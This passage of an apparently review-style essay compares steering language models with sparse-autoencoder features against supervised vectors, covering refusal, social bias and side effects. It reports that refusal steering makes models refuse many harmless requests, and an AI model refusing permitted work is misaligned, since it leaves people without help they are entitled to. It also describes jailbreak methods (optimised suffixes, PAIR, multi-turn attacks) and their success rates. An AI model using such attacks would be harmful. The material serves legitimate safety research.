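SHIFT involves both discovering a concept and acting on a known one. Listing and reading the 67 features is discovery, and it could have revealed the problem to a developer who had never thought of gender. A gender probe can't do that, because somebody has to decide to train it. Switching off the 55 features acts on a concept that is known by then, and here SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do worse partly because the reconstruction loses information, but this doesn't apply to SHIFT, which leaves the unreconstructed part of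 the activation in place.

The case supports their claim about discovery only in principle, because the researchers had planted the bias, and it is a modest counterexample to the claim about action. A better test of discovery would give the features to readers who don't know what is wrong with the training data, and would include some classifiers with nothing wrong. Once the readers had identified a possible bias, the developer could collect labels for it and compare switching off the features with LEACE and with balanced training.

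## What else changes when refusal or social bias is steered

Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier with almost no loss of accuracy, but that classifier performed only one task. In a chat model, which performs many, an edit that improves one task can damage others. Two studies from late 2024 measured this damage when steering with SAE features, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for social bias. Neither tested a supervised vector on the same task, so on their own they can't show whether the damage is specific to SAEs.

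### Refusing more harmful requests

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They trained a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6. To find candidates, they used a single prompt asking how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal. To choose between them, they clamped each feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 labelled prompts from Wild Guard, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, some disguised as role play or research. The main experiments used the feature that most increased refusals of harmful requests.

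The table gives results in percent, with refusal rates on Wild Guard. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Attention steering makes 64 selected attention heads attend more to a safety instruction in the prompt.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
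|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Second refusal feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Main feature at 12, only on prompts that a classifier flags | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 84.7 |

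At a steering strength of 10, refusals of harmful requests rose by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. Most requests to a chat model are harmless, so most of the extra refusals would be mistakes.

The losses on the three benchmarks are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers. The model gave more wrong answers, even in subjects such as mathematics. On MMLU it also chose option C far too often, so some of that loss may come from a bias towards one letter rather than lost knowledge. That bias can't explain the even larger drop on GSM8K, which has no answer options.

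Resisting some attacks lowered benchmark scores more than resisting others. Some attacks append a string of characters optimised by computer to make the model comply. Clamping two refusal features to only 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the strings work by suppressing refusal features, which clamping prevents. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Clamping the main feature to 4 had almost no effect on this attack. Reducing its success rate from 91% to 10% required clamping the feature to 12, the strength that severely lowered the benchmark scores.

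O'Brien and colleagues also tested conversations that become harmful over several turns. Clamping the main feature to 12 reduced the attack success rate from 56% to 33%, and a safety instruction in the prompt reduced it to 29%. These figures are uncertain, because an appendix reports a 71% success rate for multi-turn attacks with what appears to be the same instruction, which has identical scores on single requests. They take the discrepancy as a sign that it is hard to use a language model as the judge.

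### Reconstruction, strength or the wrong feature

The SAE's imperfect copy of the activation can't explain losses of 30 or 40 points. O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back in, so it cancelled out. They also ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without steering, and MMLU fell by 2.3 points while the other two scores rose slightly.

The loss of capability depends heavily on steering strength. Raising the main feature's strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering a refusal feature at a strength of 1.5 increased these refusals from 60% to 73%. MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K didn't fall. Doubling the strength raised refusals to 82%, but GSM8K fell from 81% to 7%.

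The damage also depends on which feature is steered, and the team's selection rule probably made it worse. On the 250 prompts, the unsteered model refused harmful requests about 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Steering the main feature reduced this gap to 32 points, because the model then refused 65% of the harmless prompts and 97% of the harmful ones. Steering the second refusal feature widened the gap to about 67 points. A developer who ranked features by this gap would have picked the second one. The table shows that, with this feature steered, the model refuses far fewer harmless requests and keeps most of its GSM8K score. Its MMLU score is still 11 points below normal, so better selection wouldn't have removed all the damage.

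O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores more than clamping the refusal feature did, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They attribute the damage to feature steering in general rather than to a trade-off between safety and ability. The experiment shows that damage isn't specific to refusal, but the same clamp value can be a much stronger intervention for one feature than for another.

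The choice of layer is another possible cause that the team didn't test. They chose layer 6 of 32 because the SAE had by far the lowest training loss there, but that isn't much evidence of where steering works. Arad and colleagues later found that features with a strong, predictable effect on the output are rare in the first half of a model.

Steering only when necessary removed most of the damage, as the last row of the table shows. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier decided when to steer. It came from the same project as the test prompts, so it may do less well on other prompts. A developer who has such a classifier could also refuse every request it flags, which would stop at least as many harmful ones. Steering makes more sense for borderline prompts, a use that O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

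Using the feature's own activation to decide when to steer worked poorly. Instead of clamping the feature, the team multiplied the value the encoder gave it, so that text where the feature was inactive would stay unedited. With a factor of 500, the MMLU score was below 2%, far worse than guessing, while refusals of harmful requests on a second test, XSTest, had risen by only one point. The encoder must therefore give the feature some value on ordinary exam questions, and a feature's activation is little use for limiting edits when the encoder responds to unrelated text.

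### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet by adding each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on MMLU and a medical test stayed close to normal for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

Even inside the safe range, some features had effects that weren't apparent from their labels. The team measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50 points and anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature for immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

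Anthropic attributes this to having chosen the features by the text that activates them rather than by their effects. Another possible cause is that views are correlated in the training text. If people who oppose abortion are more likely to oppose immigration in that text, the model may have learned the link, and steering towards one view would also steer towards the other. A supervised vector built from texts for and against abortion could easily pick up the same correlation.

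Two features did better. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories with at most a slight loss of accuracy. In a preliminary test from the same research, prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features, which is a reason to try a prompt first.

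Later work makes the safe range look less reassuring. Izawa and colleagues' steered models became incoherent while their MMLU scores barely changed. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that steering the features may have preserved ability because it changed very little. That can't be true of the anti-abortion feature, but it could be true of others, such as the immigration feature. A safe range shared by all 29 features is of little use to a developer unless steering them within that range also has an effect.

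### Comparing side effects at equal effect

Any method looks harmless if it is weak enough, so for a fair comparison, a developer has to adjust the strengths of two methods until both change the target behaviour by the same amount before comparing the damage. The figures in this table are invented. They show the points lost on a benchmark when two methods raise refusals of harmful requests from 60% to various levels.

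| Harmful requests refused (invented) | Loss with a supervised vector | Loss with an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 90% | 12 | 25 |

At any given refusal rate, the feature does at least twice as much damage as the vector, but results published at different strengths can hide this. Suppose one group tests the vector at a strength that gives 90% refusals and reports a loss of 12 points, while another tests the feature at a strength that gives 70% and reports a loss of 3. The feature then appears to do a quarter of the damage. Dividing each loss by the gain in refusals doesn't fix this, because the vector loses 0.4 points per point gained (12/30) and the feature loses 0.3 (3/10). The division assumes that damage grows in proportion to the effect, but it usually grows faster.

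In the Llama experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, two refusal features at a strength of 2 give GSM8K scores of 71.7% and 76.6%. But the model refuses fewer harmful requests with the first feature. That feature needs a strength of 2.5 to match the second's refusal rate of 76.5%, which lowers its GSM8K score to 38.9%. The GSM8K gap is therefore 38 points at equal refusal rates, compared with 5 at equal strength.

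Comparing two features at one matched refusal rate isn't enough either. At strength 3, the model refuses 81% of harmful requests with the first feature and 82% with the second, and it scores about 7% on GSM8K with either. With the second feature, it scores far higher on TruthfulQA (60% against 24%) but slightly lower on MMLU. Which feature is better therefore depends on how many refusals the developer needs and which abilities matter. Researchers should report results for each method at several strengths and on several tests of ability.

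### Are supervised vectors any cleaner?

The attention steering in the first table and the main SAE feature at 10 both refuse about 91% of harmful requests. Their MMLU and GSM8K scores are within about 2 points of each other. Attention steering does better on TruthfulQA but refuses more harmless requests. It uses no SAE, and the team chose its heads by their scores on a task with toxic prompts. So a supervised method without sparse features did roughly as much damage for the same gain.

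Shifting activations along a supervised refusal direction can also lower general performance, according to a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues cite. Lee and colleagues proposed steering only on some inputs as a remedy. O'Brien and colleagues also cite work showing that supervised directions can weaken refusal as well as strengthen it. They didn't run a supervised vector on Phi-3 Mini themselves, although the Wild Guard labels would have been enough to compute a difference in means.

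For social bias, *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trains a supervised vector for each of eight kinds of bias, with 300 examples per vector. It picks the layer where a linear classifier best separates the two classes and sets the steering strength on a validation set. Tuning on validation data is good practice for either approach, but choosing the layer this way is more questionable, because AxBench found that good detection often goes with poor steering.

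Anthropic states that it didn't compare its features with vectors computed from labelled examples. Outside researchers can't make this comparison for Claude 3 Sonnet because they don't have access to the model's activations or the SAE. With an open model, they could compute a vector for each bias from 300 labelled examples, find SAE features for the same biases, and adjust the steering strengths so that both methods change the score in the intended BBQ category by the same amount. They could then compare the off-target effects in the other eight categories.

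### A task with known attributes

In most steering experiments, the perfect edit is unknown. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task where it can be worked out. GPT-2 Small, an early model, must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice and which of the two comes first.

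For every value $x$ of an attribute $A$, they computed a supervised feature, which is a difference between averages:

$$u_{A=x} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid A=x] - \mathbb{E}[h] .$$

To change Mary to Alice, they subtract the feature for Mary and add the one for Alice:

$$h' = h - u_{A=\text{Mary}} + u_{A=\text{Alice}} .$$

The perfect edit replaces $h$ with the activation from the same sentence with Alice in it. *Edit accuracy* is the share of cases in which the approximate edit gives the same next word as the perfect edit.

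The SAE version removes one feature and adds one. A high edit accuracy alone wouldn't show that this is a targeted edit. An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of the two names and their order, and swapping one such feature would replace all the information about the sentence at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure the size of the edit, as the share of the reconstruction that the removed feature supplies:

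$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i\cdot(\hat h-b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat h-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2} .$$

A good edit has high accuracy and a low weight.

SAEs of the original design, which penalises the sum of the feature activations, did much worse than the supervised features. Two newer designs, gated and especially top-k SAEs, were competitive with the supervised features. Some of the side effects seen with older SAEs may therefore be avoidable with newer designs.

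The conditions were very favourable, however. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one type, and the top-k version used exactly three active features, one for each attribute. Results were best when the algorithm chose features by comparing the edited activation with the correct one, which the developer would need to have already. With SAEs of the original design, training on general web text made the edits worse still. Refusal also has no short list of known attributes. This is a problem for supervised features too, because somebody has to name the attributes before computing the averages.

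### Features that depend on layer, strength and context

Using public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's earlier steering demonstrations. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

Other features were less reliable. One in layer 29 has the description "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff". When the team turned it down, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A developer who wanted to stop a model from discussing coffee might not think to test for this side effect. Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have the same description, but all three steer the model differently.

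The effect of steering a tennis feature depended on the strength. At a strength of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and the text didn't mention tennis. At 2, the model wrote about tennis. Some features needed a strength of 10 or 15, so the shared range that Anthropic found doesn't seem to apply here, though the two teams defined strength differently. Steering in early layers often made the output chaotic, and steering in late layers had little effect.

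The public SAEs also contain features that are active on more than 90% of tokens, including one whose description mentions climate change. Clamping such a feature to zero would change the model's activations on nearly every token, so the edit would lack the selectivity that makes sparse features attractive.

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and don't estimate how common the problems are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses. That seems a fair reason to test each feature, but their examples can't show that supervised vectors would be more reliable. Braun and colleagues' supervised vectors also damaged summaries at high steering strengths.

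### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate feature at several strengths takes a lot of computation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks whether a developer can rule out the worst candidates first. Duan measured the side effects of 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict them from statistics that don't require steering. These statistics include how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and how strongly the direction favours particular output words.

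There is a simple reason to expect this to work. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the strength of a later feature $j$, then a small push of size $\alpha$ along $d_f$ changes it by about

$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f .$$

A direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many later features.

Duan measured two kinds of side effect. *Stability* is how consistently a feature changes the model's word scores in the same direction across texts. *Collateral* is the number of later SAE features that change noticeably. The first two columns of the table give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on features left out of the fitting. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and 0 would be no better than chance. For the last column, he selected new features that the method predicted to be clean or messy, steered with them on new texts, and divided collateral by the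 total change in the word scores.

| Model | Stability, rank correlation | Collateral, rank correlation | Collateral per unit of effect, clean against messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 3.49 against 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 against 0.71, not significant |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 against 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.21 against 0.28 |

The correlations are moderate, and the method predicted better than how often or how strongly a feature is active. In Llama, the features it selected as clean had about a quarter less collateral than those it selected as messy, but they weren't significantly more stable. In the two smallest models, the clean features were more stable. The best single predictor differed from model to model, and when Duan replaced Llama's SAE with one four times as large, the clean features no longer had an advantage in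 collateral. A developer would therefore have to refit the method for each model and SAE by steering with a few hundred features and measuring the results before predicting the rest.

Dividing by the effect brings the comparison closer to one at equal effect, but it has the weakness shown in the invented example. Duan reduces that weakness by comparing groups with similar predicted effects, and in Llama the actual effects were also nearly identical. But "effect" here means any change in the word scores, wanted or not, so a feature can count as clean without changing refusals at all. A feature that disturbs few later features could also still lower GSM8K scores, which the study didn't measure.
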